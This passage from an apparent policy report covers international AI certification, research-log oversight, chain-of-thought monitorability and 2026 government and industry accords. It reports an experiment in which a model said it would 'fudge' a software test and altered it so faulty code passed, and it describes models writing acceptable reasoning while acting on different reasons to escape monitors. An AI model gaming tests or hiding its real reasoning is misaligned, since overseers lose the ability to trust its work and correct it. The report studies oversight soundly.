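In the stronger version of the proposal, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to become certified. International agreements are often weak because punishing a violator burdens the country that does it, so each member would rather leave it to another. Under this proposal, the punishment is automatic, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one very large market left, others might follow.

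A developer would have to submit information about training methods, data and hardware before starting a large training run, even for a research model it never sells. The proposed standards don't include a record of each experiment, but member states could require one as a condition of the licence for AI firms.

The proposal also protects trade secrets better than the others. An American regulator would read the California laboratory's logs, and the EU would learn only whether that regulator was reliable. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because it was concerned about helping its competitors, and that concern would carry less weight if the details stayed with a domestic agency. But the EU would have to trust the certificate, and it would still not know why the agents dropped thirty-eight changes.

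A small number of members could be enough because the United States and China have most of the computing power, but neither could easily be left out. The United States has no federal agency that licenses AI developers, so the organisation could not certify it today. If the EU joined without the United States and followed the organisation's rules, it would have to ban the models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at once, including those from companies with perfect records. This would immediately hurt European businesses, so developers would reasonably doubt that the EU would impose the ban.

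Trager and colleagues point to aviation, shipping and money laundering as areas where similar arrangements work. The Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, found that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This shows that pressure on countries can change their laws. Trager and colleagues admit that it is much harder to measure whether money laundering has fallen. A country could similarly pass a good law on research records and enforce it badly.

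Trager and colleagues also argue that governments can move quickly, since 52 of them negotiated the founding convention for civil aviation in about a month in 1944. But those governments all wanted planes to land safely, and none was worried that safety inspectors would help a rival overtake it. Trager and colleagues point out that powerful states have less in common on AI than on aviation.

### The cost of keeping agents' reasoning readable

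An agreement could cover AI models' chains of thought rather than whole research records. A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the agents had a bad reason for dropping a change, it would be most likely to appear there. Delaney, Guest and Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, examined how to keep this reasoning monitorable in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They cite experiments in which a model wrote that it would "fudge" a software test and then altered the test so that faulty code passed.

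Developers may soon have a reason to give up readable reasoning. A model could pass long lists of numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", from one step to the next instead of words, and this might get more work out of the same chips. The laboratory could still log everything its agents did, but nobody could read their reasoning.

Delaney and colleagues say the right policy depends on the size of what they call the monitorability tax, meaning how much developers lose by keeping reasoning readable compared with what society gains. If the tax is low, companies could simply agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable. If it is higher, a government might need to pass a national law or buy only from developers whose models reason readably. An international agreement becomes necessary if governments fear that a national law would send research abroad or leave their own industry behind.

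Nobody knows how large the tax will be. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes it in terms of the extra computing power needed to run a model. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, one of the think tank paper's co-authors reports asking a small, informal group of technical researchers how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time AI matches human abilities. Their median guess was ten times, but the guesses varied enormously. The co-author suspected that coordination would fail if the gain exceeded about three times.

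The example of the invented developer from the cost comparison leads to a similar conclusion. If unreadable agents do *g* times as much work with the same chips, a developer that keeps its agents readable loses a share 1 − 1/*g* of the progress it would otherwise make. The table shows what the developer would do if only the EU required readable reasoning in research for models sold there and the developer could still split its research.

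| Efficiency gain from unreadable reasoning | Progress lost by staying readable | Cost of splitting ($ billion a year) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 9% | 1.1 | Split |
| 2 times | 50% | 3.6 | Split |
| 3 times | 67% | 4.6 | Leave Europe |
| 10 times | 90% | 6.0 | Leave Europe |

With these figures, the developer leaves if the gain exceeds about 2.3 times. Below that it stays, but most of its research still becomes unreadable. Only a rule that also bound its competitors would change that.

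Companies have started on the voluntary option. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, issued non-binding recommendations to its members in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). The brief recommended publishing tests of how readable their models' reasoning is. It also recommended that they avoid training models to make their reasoning "look nice", since a model might then learn to write acceptable reasons and act on different ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper, proposed four indicators for developers to publish and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one.

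Temporary agreements could also do harm. The think tank co-author worries that if an agreement collapsed after companies had held back for a few years, they would all apply enormous computing power to the newly permitted designs at once, and AI capabilities might jump dangerously. Any lasting agreement would have to let its members check on one another. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on such checks. Checking would be hardest for research models that never go on sale.

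### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a review by a committee of the board. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they don't depend on a sale, as the EU's rules do. But they are meant to stop models from hacking or helping with weapons, and an auditor could approve them without reading any research logs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

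CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. If those standards required companies to keep agents' logs, the auditors would have records to inspect, but the White House statement did not mention logs.

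In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different names for the subject, which Washington calls "super intelligence" and Beijing calls AI. Before a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would include sharing best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Shared testing methods could eventually help the two governments compare research records, but neither has proposed that.

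Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so American support for an organisation that certifies countries is unlikely for now.
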